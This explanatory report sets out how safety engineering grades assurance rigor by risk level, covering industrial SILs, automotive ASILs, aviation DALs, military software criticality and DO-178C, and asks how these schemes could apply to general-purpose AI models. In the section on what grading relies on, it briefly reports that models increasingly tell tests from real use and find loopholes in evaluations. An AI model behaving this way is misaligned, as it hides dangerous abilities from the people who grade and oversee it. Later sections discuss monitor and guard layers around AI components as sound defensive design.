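# Grading assurance rigor by risk level for general-purpose AI models

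## What graded assurance is, and what makes a model general-purpose

Graded assurance is the practice of demanding stronger evidence of safety for the parts of a system whose failure would do more harm. Engineers use it for aircraft, railways, medical devices and weapons, largely because checking every part as thoroughly as the most dangerous ones would cost too much. They work out what harm each function could do if it failed, and spend more on checking the functions that could do the most. Governments and AI companies now do something similar with general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. They sort models into tiers and place heavier duties on the developers of models they judge more dangerous.

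Airliner certification is an example of graded assurance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves airliner designs in the United States, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance for manufacturers on how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe. In a rule that took effect the same year, the FAA included flight controls among the systems that need such an assessment. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing normally falls into the agency's worst class, catastrophic. The manufacturer has to show that no single failure can cause this outcome and that its average probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate that rate just by running the equipment. The evidence has to come from redundancy in the design, analysis of how failures could combine,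 and close control over how engineers develop the system.

The FAA treats the seat-back screen on the same aircraft very differently. It puts passenger entertainment among the systems whose failure should have "no safety effect", and it sets no limit on how often such a system may fail. The manufacturer only has to show that the equipment, working or broken, does not disturb the systems that matter for safety or hurt anyone directly, for instance by catching fire or exposing passengers to high voltage. Between the two extremes the FAA has three more classes (minor, major and hazardous), with ceilings of roughly one failure per thousand, hundred thousand and ten million flight hours respectively.

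Software makes the cost problem worse. Engineers could once test simple equipment under every condition it would meet. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex, integrated systems, because nobody can list all their possible states, or impractical, because there would be too many tests to run. Manufacturers may then use what the agency calls development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation. This work has no natural stopping point, because manufacturers can always review the code again. The FAA says the severity of what could happen to the aircraft should determine how rigorous the work is.

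### The vocabulary, and the two steps of grading

In this field, a hazard is a state or event of a system that can lead to harm in a given setting. The setting matters because jammed flight controls endanger everyone on board at 10,000 metres but mostly just need repair in an empty hangar. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for American military equipment, uses "mishap" for the unplanned harmful event that a hazard may lead to. Severity is the size of the harm, measured in deaths, injuries, environmental damage or money. Risk combines severity with the probability that the mishap will happen.

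Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. A safe system still lacks assurance if nobody has enough evidence to justify that confidence. Rigor is how much evidence the people in charge require, what kind they require, and how independent its reviewers are.

Engineers mostly set the rigor of software assurance by severity rather than by risk, which also depends on the probability of failure. The Department of Defense explains that the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine, and that historical data don't help because most software is specific to its application. Assurance work is also more or less supposed to find out how likely the software is to fail, so engineers can't use that likelihood to decide how rigorous the work should be. The department therefore replaces probability with the amount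 of control the software has over dangerous equipment, which an engineer can determine from the design.

In every grading scheme, somebody assigns a grade and a rule attaches duties to it. In the department's scheme, an engineer assigns the grade by choosing one of four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic, and one of five categories of control, from autonomous command of hazardous hardware down to no safety impact. A table converts the pair into a criticality index between 1 and 5. Software that could kill people and runs without any chance for a person or a backup to step in gets a 1. Software gets a 3 if it only gives an operator information about the same lethal hazard and the operator does not have to act on that information to avoid a mishap.

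A separate list sets the duties for each index. At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have concluded that the software has no bearing on safety. A programme manager can leave the index 1 work undone, but the department then requires the records to state that the software contributes a high risk, and the manager must either fund the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk.

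Assigning the grade and choosing the duties that follow from it can go wrong separately. If lethal software is graded too low, it may get no safety testing at all. Even if the grade is right, engineers may run every required test and still miss the fault because the duties were badly chosen. People arguing about AI models disagree both about grading, such as whether the amount of computation that went into a model is a sensible way to identify the dangerous ones, and about what the developers of those models should then have to do. A person can reasonably like one part of a scheme and dislike the other.

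### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model performs many distinct tasks competently, and companies can build it into many different products. The same model may summarise a contract, write a program and explain a blood test. The EU AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, similarly defines such a model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

This breadth comes from how developers make the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images, audio or other data. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, and adjust the strengths of the connections between units whenever the network makes mistakes. These strengths, called weights, make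 up most of the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

Post-training then refines the base model. Developers may train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones (reinforcement learning). Either method can specialise a model. For example, a developer could fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pre-training, so people other than the original developer can often do it, whereas developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

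The calculations later in this report use a hypothetical language model, called the example model. It has 4×10^11 (400 billion) parameters, and its developer trains it on 1.5×10^13 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is dense, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token. Its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is about 3.6×10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

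Engineers who design flight controls start with a list of functions and can assess what would happen if each one were lost. Nobody writes such a list for the example model. Its abilities emerge from training, sometimes unpredictably, and the developer discovers them largely by testing the model. A grader therefore has to identify the model's functions before ranking them by the harm they could do.

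### Models, systems and the parties around them

People usually use a model as part of a system, which is a product that also includes components such as an interface, tools and safeguards. In the survey's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and connections to other software.

Law and scholarship distinguish models from systems less clearly than the example suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a closely related term but only 43 of a model, many of which defined a model only as part of a system. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the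 arrangement of the network), while a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The European Commission applies similar reasoning to AI agents, which use tools to pursue goals. An agent normally counts as a system because it usually has some kind of interface.

The distinction between a model and the system built on it matters for grading because either can be the source of a problem. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model, having found that components of the application had elicited the material. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after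 OpenAI added disclosures, but these were changes to the system, and whatever the model had absorbed from the data may well have stayed in its weights.

Components outside the model can also make it more or less dangerous. A filter may block harmful requests before they reach the model, or harmful answers before they reach the user. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, remember and use tools, allows a model that would otherwise only write text to make purchases and run computer commands. Two systems with identical weights can therefore need different grades.

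At least three parties share responsibility for all this. The developer trains the model and releases it, either by keeping the weights on its own computers and selling access, or by publishing them for anyone to download. A downstream company builds a product on the model, and the user gives that product tasks. Sometimes one firm is both developer and downstream company, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The chain can also be longer, since under *Recital 100* of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, a system built on a general-purpose model may itself be general-purpose and be built into other systems.

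Suppose one company builds a recipe app on the example model, and another builds an assistant that helps hospital nurses decide which patients a doctor should see first. The developer knows how it trained the model and can test it at length, but may never hear of either product. The company that built the hospital assistant knows about the nurses and patients and can add safeguards suited to them, but it probably knows little about the model's training. A nurse may also ask the assistant about a drug dose, a use that neither the developer nor that company had in mind.

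### What grading relies on

For an airliner, grading depends on conditions that aviation can largely meet, which makes them easy to overlook. One is that the grader already knows the use when assigning the grade. The FAA's requirement covers equipment as installed on the aircraft, and the Department of Defense has its engineers identify hazards from factors that include the intended use and the operating environment. A flat display panel has no grade of its own because its use depends on where it is installed. It shows films in a seat back and may show the airspeed in the cockpit. The aircraft manufacturer knows which panel goes where. The developer of the example model is in a position closer to that of the panel factory, except that its customers may also include hospitals, banks and recipe apps.

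Grading also relies on it being hard to lower the grade without lowering the danger. There are many legitimate ways to lower a grade. If engineers give autonomous, potentially lethal software several independent backups, its index in the military scheme should fall from 1 to 2, because the software alone can no longer cause the mishap. An aircraft manufacturer has a financial interest in the grade, but it cannot plausibly dispute what happens when an aircraft loses its flight controls. AI models are often graded on things that are easier to manipulate, such as training compute, which the developer chooses, or scores on tests of dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

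Finally, the grade has to stay valid after release. Military programme offices monitor changes in a system's users, interfaces, software and missions for as long as it is in service, and if they discover a new hazard or a higher risk, the responsible authority has to decide again whether to accept it. This is feasible when an office knows where the equipment is and who may alter it. General-purpose models change in more ways, and more people can change them. Developers keep fine-tuning them and connecting them to new sources of information. Even if its weights stay the same, a model can do more once someone gives it better tools or more computing power to reason with before it answers. The survey's experts found that from January 2025 improvements came increasingly from post-training and from this extra computing at the time of use. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall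 them, and anyone with the skill and some computing power can train the model further without telling whoever graded it.

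## How integrity levels are derived from hazards

An integrity level is the grade engineers give a safety function or the component that performs it. The criticality index for American military software is one example, and the process industries, carmakers and aircraft manufacturers each have their own scheme. All of these schemes start from hazards, but they use different facts and combine them differently.

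### Industrial plant: the gap between actual and tolerable risk

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000), by the safety consultant Felix Redmill, explains how engineers derive a SIL. They start with the equipment, such as a chemical reactor, and its ordinary control system. They list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, and compare it with the risk they will tolerate. If the risk is too high, they can redesign the reactor and repeat the analysis, or they can add a safety function, such as a trip that cuts off the feed when the pressure gets too high. The SIL is a target for how dependable that function must be.

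Suppose the control system lets the pressure climb dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average, and the vessel will burst every time unless the trip works. Each of these occasions is a demand on the trip. The owner will tolerate 5×10^-5 bursts a year, which is one in 20,000 years. The burst rate equals the demand rate multiplied by the probability that the trip fails when needed, so the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand is

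5×10^-5 ÷ 0.1 = 5×10^-4.

The trip may therefore fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which falls within the SIL 3 band of 10^-4 to 10^-3.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
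| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, uses the low-demand column for functions needed at most once a year, and the hourly rates for those needed more often. The two columns differ by a factor of 10^4 because, as Redmill explains, a year has roughly that many hours. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* covers functions below SIL 1, which cut a risk by a factor of ten or less.

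The integrity level the trip needs depends on the rest of the plant. If the vessel also has a relief valve that works nine times out of ten, the vessel would burst only 0.01 times a year without the trip. The trip can then fail once in 200 demands, so SIL 2 is enough. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. A power cut that disabled both the control system and the trip would invalidate it, and Redmill wants a very strong argument for independence before anyone relies on it.

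An owner could also get a lower SIL by claiming that the control system rarely fails. Under IEC 61508, the owner cannot claim fewer than 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, or about one every eleven years, unless the control system itself meets the standard.

### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers choose a system that does something for the whole vehicle, list the ways it could malfunction, and combine each malfunction with a driving situation. They rate the resulting event on three scales, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) sets out:

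- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries.
- Exposure is how often the vehicle is in that driving situation, from E0, almost never, to E4, very frequently.
- Controllability is whether an average driver could avoid the harm. It runs from C0 to C3, and C3 is the hardest to control.

The standard presents the result as a table, which is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is 6 or less, or if any rating is zero, the event gets no ASIL and the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough. Leaving out the zeros, there are 36 possible combinations, of which only one leads to ASIL D and half lead to no ASIL.

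Suppose an electric car's motor suddenly delivers full power in city traffic while people are crossing just ahead. Someone could die (S3), cars are often in city traffic (E4), and the driver has almost no time to react (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the engineers must assign ASIL D to the goal of preventing this event. If the fault can occur only when the car is towing a heavy trailer, and the engineers rate towing in the city as E2, the sum falls to 8 and the goal drops to ASIL B, even though the danger to pedestrians and the driver's ability to react are unchanged.

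Exposure describes the traffic situation, not the fault. The engineers don't estimate how likely the motor is to malfunction, because limiting that likelihood is the purpose of the ASIL. They don't write down a tolerable number of deaths per year either. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a study of how standards for automated driving represent risk, points out that ISO 26262 handles risk implicitly, inside the ratings. A carmaker who disagrees with the tolerable risk therefore can't change one number and see what happens, as a plant owner using an IEC 61508 calculation can.

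Controllability becomes important as cars drive themselves. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) predicts that some systems will move to higher ASILs because drivers will be less available to step in. A hazard rated S3 and E4 is ASIL B if almost any attentive driver could control it (C1). If the driver is asleep and controllability becomes C3, the same hazard is ASIL D.

Adding the ratings is trivial, so the difficulty lies in assigning them. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), ISO 26262 has no truly objective rating method and relies on the skills and mental models of experts. The German car industry association has compiled statistics on driving situations to help engineers rate exposure, but even the meaning of exposure is unclear. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that engineers can read it as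 how often a situation occurs or as the share of operating time it takes up. Starting a car happens several times a day but lasts only a few seconds, so its exposure rating is high if based on frequency and low if based on duration.

Some engineers think the ratings come out too high. In *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016), several hazards reached ASIL C mostly because cars spend so much time on highways and city roads. The paper argues that some of the dangerous combinations, such as a malfunction at high speed on a city street, are much rarer than city driving in general, and that an inflated rating makes testing and development more expensive. This is a fair point, but engineers could use the same reasoning to lower almost any rating by dividing driving into narrower situations until each one looks rare.

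Language models have not yet automated these ratings reliably. *SAFARI* (2026) tested 18 set-ups of language models on this kind of analysis. The best, which used GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 out of 1 for assigning ASILs, on a measure that weights every level equally. A small set of fixed rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the set-ups. In every case, a program converted the ratings of severity, exposure and controllability into ASILs, so the errors came from those ratings. The low scores may be better evidence about the models than about how far human experts would agree.

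### Aircraft: severity alone

Aviation engineers work out what would happen if each of an aircraft's functions stopped or malfunctioned, allowing for the phase of flight, the weather and other external events. The FAA classifies the result by its worst effect on the aircraft, the passengers and the crew. A slight increase in the pilots' workload, such as a routine change of flight plan, is minor. A workload so heavy that they might not fly accurately is hazardous, and multiple deaths are catastrophic.

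The class sets a maximum probability for the failure and a development assurance level (DAL), which governs how rigorously engineers develop the software and electronics. The letters for these levels come from industry guidelines that the FAA accepts.

| Worst effect of the failure | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 or less | A |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 or less | B |
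| Major | 10^-5 or less | C |
| Minor | 10^-3 or less | D |
| No safety effect | no limit | E |

If one of several airspeed displays goes blank and the pilots can read the others, the failure may be only minor. But if every display shows the same wrong speed without any warning, the pilots could stall the aircraft, which would probably be catastrophic. Software that could cause this second failure would normally need level A.

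The probability in the table is an hourly average over a typical flight, so a failure with a probability of 4×10^-9 during a four-hour flight averages 10^-9 per hour. The FAA interprets "on the order of" with some leeway and may let a manufacturer exceed the two strictest limits by a factor of three.

In the reactor example, engineers following IEC 61508 calculated a required probability and read the SIL from it. In aviation, severity determines the probability limit and the DAL separately, so engineers cannot justify a lower DAL by arguing that the software is unlikely to fail.

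### Military software: severity and degree of control

The Department of Defense also begins with severity. It counts a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million as catastrophic, for example, and an injury that doesn't cost a day's work as negligible. Its full table for converting severity and control into the criticality index is:

| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
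|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This input matters for AI agents because the same model can have very different amounts of control. Suppose a military base uses an agent in its water treatment plant, where a large overdose of chlorine could kill people. If the agent sets the dosing pump directly and nothing could catch a mistake in time, its control is autonomous and its index is 1. If an independent sensor leaves time to shut off the pump, the agent is semi-autonomous, but the index is still 1 because the hazard is lethal. The index would be 2 only if an operator had to complete every command and the plant had several independent safeguards against an overdose. It would be 3 if the agent only wrote background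 notes that the operators could safely ignore.

Keeping a person involved does not always lower the index. The department also treats software as semi-autonomous if it displays a warning that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident. Although the operator takes the final action, the accident still happens if the warning is wrong or late.

Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, researchers working for the US Navy, tried this scheme on machine learning in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021). They invented a system in which two walking robots deliver hazardous packages. A neural network guides each robot over the last stretch by recognising the recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The researchers found that the code analysis required at index 1, the top of the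 scale, would probably be impossible to complete for a trained network. They therefore recommend reducing the software's control to the redundant category wherever the hazard is catastrophic. They expect this to be hard, since an AI component is often the only part of a system that analyses the data and decides what to do.

### Facts that come from outside the component

In all four derivations, engineers needed facts they could not learn by examining the component. The reactor trip's SIL depended on how often the pressure rises and whether there was a relief valve. The car motor's ASIL depended on where people drive and how quickly they can react. The airspeed software's level depended on what the pilots could see on the other screens, and the agent's index depended on the pump. The developer of the example model, like the factory that makes display panels, does not have such facts about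 most of the products its customers will build.

Engineers also have to know what counts as a failure. A high-pressure trip, for example, has failed if the pressure passes the limit and the feed keeps flowing. *Risk Management Core* notes that ISO 26262 covers only functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctioning equipment. A companion standard for cars, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. Much of the concern about general-purpose models is about this second kind of hazard. A model that writes effective malware for a criminal has done what its user asked, so it is not obvious which function has failed.

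### Misused levels and unproven failure rates

Integrity levels have had critics within safety engineering for a long time. Redmill supports the basic idea but gives many examples of misuse. Suppliers describe a product as "a SIL 3 pump", although a pump has no SIL until somebody knows what depends on it. Engineers carry a level from one standard to another, although the standards derive levels differently. Someone told him that under IEC 61508 "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". IEC 61508 did not allow this, although a British defence standard let engineers combine components in roughly this way under strict rules about independence. He worries most that levels look so simple that some practitioners work out a SIL without the thorough hazard analysis needed to get it right.

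Even a correct integrity level can leave out important properties of a system. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed after briefly losing power and took about an hour to restart, leaving controllers with an antiquated radio. The controllers needed a system that recovered quickly, but a SIL does not measure recovery time. Safety equipment can also introduce new hazards. Engineers may grade a fire suppression system by how reliably it puts out fires and overlook that it could suffocate a room full of people when there is no fire.

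A deeper criticism is that nobody has good evidence that the methods prescribed for each level achieve that level's target failure rate. Engineers can estimate failure rates for simple hardware that wears out from past failures. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are mistakes in specification or design, so engineers cannot calculate their frequency from the age of the parts. Standards therefore attach development methods to each level, and Redmill says the choice of methods rests on value judgements. Following the methods carefully does not necessarily produce software with the target failure rate, and even if it did, nobody could normally prove it.

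Testing is practical for some targets. Engineers could support the reactor trip's target of 5×10^-4 with 95% confidence by running about 6,000 simulated demands without a failure, as long as the simulations resembled real emergencies. For software that runs continuously at SIL 3, the equivalent test would take about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years. Analysts can assign a probability without such a test, but *A semi-quantitative approach for verification of Safety Integrity Level requirements* (Abrahamsen and Røed, 2010) warns that relying on assigned probabilities can hide the uncertainty in the knowledge behind them.

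Defenders of integrity levels mostly accept these points and claim less for the levels. iESM's *Application Note 9* acknowledges that people tend to use safety integrity incorrectly and offers safety engineers guidance on avoiding this. The Department of Defense says that completing the prescribed tasks increases confidence in the software and reduces the number of potential contributors to a hazard. It also requires hazard analysis to find and address the specific contributors. The FAA treats its probabilities as guidelines, and a design that meets them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. Even Redmill agrees that following the methods for a SIL increases confidence in a system, though the evidence is usually too weak to show that the system has met the target.

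This is a reasonable defence of using levels to decide where to put effort, since engineers can know that one function is more dangerous than another without knowing the failure rate of either. It doesn't justify telling the reactor's owner that SIL 3 software will fail no more than once in 2,000 demands. It also depends on the assumption that the extra work at higher levels removes dangerous faults, and the case for that still rests largely on engineering judgement.

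## What a higher level requires, and why the savings depend on separable functions

DO-178C, the guidance on airborne software that the FAA and other regulators accept, shows in detail what a higher level requires. It lists objectives, each of which is something the developer has to show, such as that the software's requirements are accurate and consistent. Some objectives need independence, which means that the person who checks the work cannot be the person who did it. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells testing tools, gives these totals:

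| Level | Objectives | With independence | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 | Level B, plus each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | 69 | 21 | Level C, plus every outcome of every decision |
| C | 62 | 8 | Level D, plus every statement in the code and abnormal inputs |
| D | 26 | 5 | Every requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the same numbers of objectives. Another common count of the independent objectives is three lower at each level from A to D, so the differences between levels are the same in both counts.

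The biggest step is from D to C, which adds 36 objectives. At level D, developers mainly show that the software's overall requirements fit those of the aircraft system and that the finished program meets them. At level C they must also write detailed requirements for the parts of the program, and check the design and source code against them. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs, for the FAA, the reasoning behind DO-178C. It reports that level B adds only seven objectives but also requires independence for 12 checks already required at level C. Level A adds just two objectives: the strictest kind of test coverage and a check on any machine code that has no counterpart in the source code.

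Stricter coverage can catch mistakes that looser coverage misses. For example, thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing, and the software should open them only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. One test with both conditions true runs the command, which is enough for level C's statement coverage. Level B also needs a test in which the reversers stay shut, and a test with both conditions false will do. But both tests would still pass if a programmer had written "or" instead of "and", and the reversers could then open in flight. Level A requires tests that show the effect of each condition separately, which would expose the mistake. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

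This work also makes ordinary testing more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is about even. If engineers were already 95% confident that the system had no faults, the same record would justify expecting about 10n more hours without failure. That 95% confidence needs a justification, however, and DO-178C provides a weaker one than its precise totals of objectives suggest. Holloway and Graydon report that the committee behind it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on why, and even less on why each belonged at a particular level.

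### Weak evidence on cost

All published cost estimates show that higher levels cost more, but the size of the increase varies widely. Solcept's *Functional Safety*, an engineering firm's comparison of the available numbers, includes one set that puts output at 3 to 12 lines of code a day for level A, 8 to 20 for B, 15 to 40 for C and 25 to 64 for D. On these figures, a line of level A code takes roughly five to eight times as much work as a line at level D. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool for verifying software, still uses the level A range and converts it to about $100 a line.

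These productivity figures seem to come from a report on aircraft radios that the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins wrote before DO-178C was published. Solcept notes that the report relies on "industry averages" whose source is unknown.

*DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, by Vance Hilderman, a consultant who sells DO-178C training, gives much lower estimates. It says that level D costs 15% more than ordinary software of medium quality, that level C takes 35% more effort than D, and that the difference between B and A is "quite minor". Solcept combines Hilderman's numbers into a ratio of about 1.5 between levels B and D. Hilderman's paper also puts the overall increase from DO-178C at 25% to 40%, which is hard to reconcile with its figures for individual levels, since 1.15 × 1.35 is already a 55% increase by level C. Suppliers' experience may explain some of the spread. In *DO-178B*, an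 Electronic Design article on the earlier version of the guidance, Hilderman said that new suppliers put the added cost at 50% to 100% and knowledgeable ones at only 20%.

Outside aviation, *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) cites an expert estimate that moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double development costs. None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison in which teams built the same software at different levels. They are good enough to show that a lower level saves money, but a company can't use them to predict how much it will save.

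### Partitioning and the highest-level rule

Grading rigor by risk level saves effort only if the critical functions are separate from the rest. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki explain that if one program performs safety functions with different SILs, IEC 61508 requires engineers to develop all of it to the highest SIL unless they can show that the functions are independent. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes a similar rule in ISO 26262, under which a requirement that serves several safety goals takes the highest ASIL among them.

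The rule exists because software components can interfere with each other. A cabin-lighting program that shares a computer with the flight controls could overwrite their memory or use up the processor time they need. Engineers prevent this by partitioning, which usually means giving each program its own memory and share of processor time, with limits enforced by the operating system. The enforcing software must meet the highest assurance level required of any program it separates, because all of those programs rely on it.

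ISO 26262 calls the goal freedom from interference. A component has it if no failure elsewhere can spread to it and make it violate a safety requirement. Engineers have to look for every route by which a failure could spread. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, for example, accept certified partitioning as evidence of independence, but they also have to assume that processor cores don't interfere through shared memory, caches, or input and output. The standard of proof is also high. Pothon (2012) notes in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that DO-178B asked developers to ensure that partition breaches were "prevented or isolated". DO-178C dropped "or isolated" because it suggested that a breach could be acceptable.

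Suppose an aircraft computer runs 100,000 lines of code. A fault in 10,000 of them could be catastrophic, while a fault in the other 90,000 would be minor. Engineers produce 8 lines a day at level A and 40 at level D, both within the published ranges. Without separation, all the code needs level A:

100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 person-days.

With separation, only the critical tenth does:

10,000 ÷ 8 + 90,000 ÷ 40 = 1,250 + 2,250 = 3,500 person-days.

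Separation saves 72% of the work. If the partitioning itself takes another 5,000 lines at level A, the saving is still 67%. But if level A takes only 1.5 times as much work as level D, which is closer to Hilderman's view, separation saves just 30%, before counting the work of partitioning. The saving also shrinks as the share of critical code grows. With the original rates and 60% of the code critical, it falls to 32%, and it is zero if engineers can't show that any of the code is non-critical.

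### Splitting one requirement between two components

Carmakers can also split a demanding requirement between components, a method ISO 26262 calls ASIL decomposition. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of one ASIL D requirement that two ASIL B components meet together. The components must be sufficiently independent, and each must satisfy the original requirement by itself.

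In the electric car whose motor might suddenly deliver full power, the motor controller could limit the power to what the driver has asked for, and a separate monitor could cut the supply if the power exceeds that amount. Either one alone would prevent the accident. Independence here requires freedom from interference, and also that the two components not fail from a common cause. If both read the same pedal sensor and it wrongly signals that the driver has asked for full power, both will allow it.

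Solcept quotes one set of automotive estimates in which ASIL B work costs two to four times as much as ordinary development and ASIL D work at least ten times as much. Leaving aside the extra hardware, two ASIL B components would then cost four to eight times as much as one ordinary component, so decomposition would be cheaper than building one component to ASIL D.

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that the split can also be very uneven, with one component carrying the full ASIL and the other needing only ordinary quality management. It recommends decomposition when a component is too complex to meet a high ASIL, when meeting it would cost too much, or when the component's makers did not follow ISO 26262. All three conditions fit large neural networks fairly well.

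### One set of weights for every task

Suppose the recipe app and the hospital assistant both use the example model. If the model were ordinary software, engineers might put the medical functions in one partition and the cooking functions in another, then spend most of their money on the medical one. But the model has no medical partition. Because it is dense, it uses all of its parameters for both a soup recipe and a drug dose. Those parameters were trained together, and fine-tuning the model for one task can change how it behaves on others. Partitioning should rule out this kind of interference.

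The tests that distinguish DO-178C's levels don't help either. In ordinary software, statement coverage shows which code no test has run. In the example model, one test with a single word of input achieves the nearest equivalent of full statement coverage, and the developer learns almost nothing from it.

Unlike dense models, many current models contain groups of parameters called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. This looks more like a partition, but developers normally train the router to improve the model's predictions, not to keep hazards apart, and every token still passes through layers that all the experts share.

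Building a harmless product on the model doesn't remove the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assurance has to show that any parts of a system not called for by its requirements have no unacceptable effect. Their example is a software library that engineers install whole when they need only a few of its mathematical functions. The recipe app needs a tiny fraction of what the example model can do. It doesn't need the model's ability to write malware or discuss drug doses, but nobody can install the model without those abilities.

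A network's functions may be separable in principle. Different tasks may well rely on partly different weights, and researchers have tried to create boundaries deliberately. A developer can leave text about a hazardous subject out of the training data, or train the model to store what it learns about that subject in chosen weights and then delete those weights. Both methods have had some success at weakening a chosen area of knowledge without much damage elsewhere, in research models much smaller than the example model.

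Removing a subject from a model helps reduce a danger, but it is far from separating the model into critical and non-critical parts. A low score on questions about dangerous biology shows only that the model answers those questions badly. To treat the remaining weights as non-critical, a developer would have to show that they can't contribute to serious harm, but general skills such as planning experiments and finding errors in a procedure are useful for both harmless and harmful work. The developer also has to know in advance which subject to remove.

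### Guards outside the model

A better reply to the argument is that engineers don't need to separate functions inside the model if they can put something trustworthy around it. Bloomfield and Rushby take this view because they think it is currently infeasible to understand a neural network well enough to be confident that it has few faults. They want systems designed with as little trust in the network as possible. They propose that simpler components, some of them conventional software with strong assurance, guard the network and intervene when it goes wrong. This is the uneven form of decomposition, in which the guard carries most or all of the required level.

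It works well for the agent that controls chlorine in the military base's water plant. A short conventional program can refuse any command that would raise the dose above a fixed limit, and engineers can check that program thoroughly. As long as the agent has no other way to control the pump, they need to know very little about the agent to be confident that it can't cause an overdose.

The guard can be simple because the dangerous outcome is a number above a known limit. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this approach depends on well-defined safety requirements, and that many guards would need AI to perceive their surroundings. In the hospital, a conventional program could compare a suggested dose with a table of maximum doses, but it could not tell whether the assistant was right to put a patient with chest pain behind one with a head injury. A guard that could judge this would probably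 be another language model, which would need assurance of its own. If its developer had trained it on much the same data, it might make the same mistakes as the assistant, and then the two would not be independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is to have a simpler or different system watch each AI guard, and so on until the last layer is conventional software. This probably makes the whole system safer, but it gives strong assurance only if the last layer can detect the harm. That is plausible for an overdose of chlorine and much less so for bad advice written in fluent prose.

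### Safeguards for one hazardous domain
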